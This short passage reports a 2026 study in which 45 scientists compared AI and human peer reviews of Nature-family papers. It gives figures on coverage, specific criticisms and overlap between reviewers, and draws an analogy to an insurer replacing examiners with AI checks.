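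*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a more detailed comparison, in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had commented on, but made only 46% of the panel's specific criticisms. Most of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct. The AI reviewers also repeated one another more than people did, with an overlap of 20.9% between two AI reviewers and 3.4% between two humans. An insurer that replaced three examiners with three AI checks would therefore probably get less variety than it expected, though each check would cost very little.
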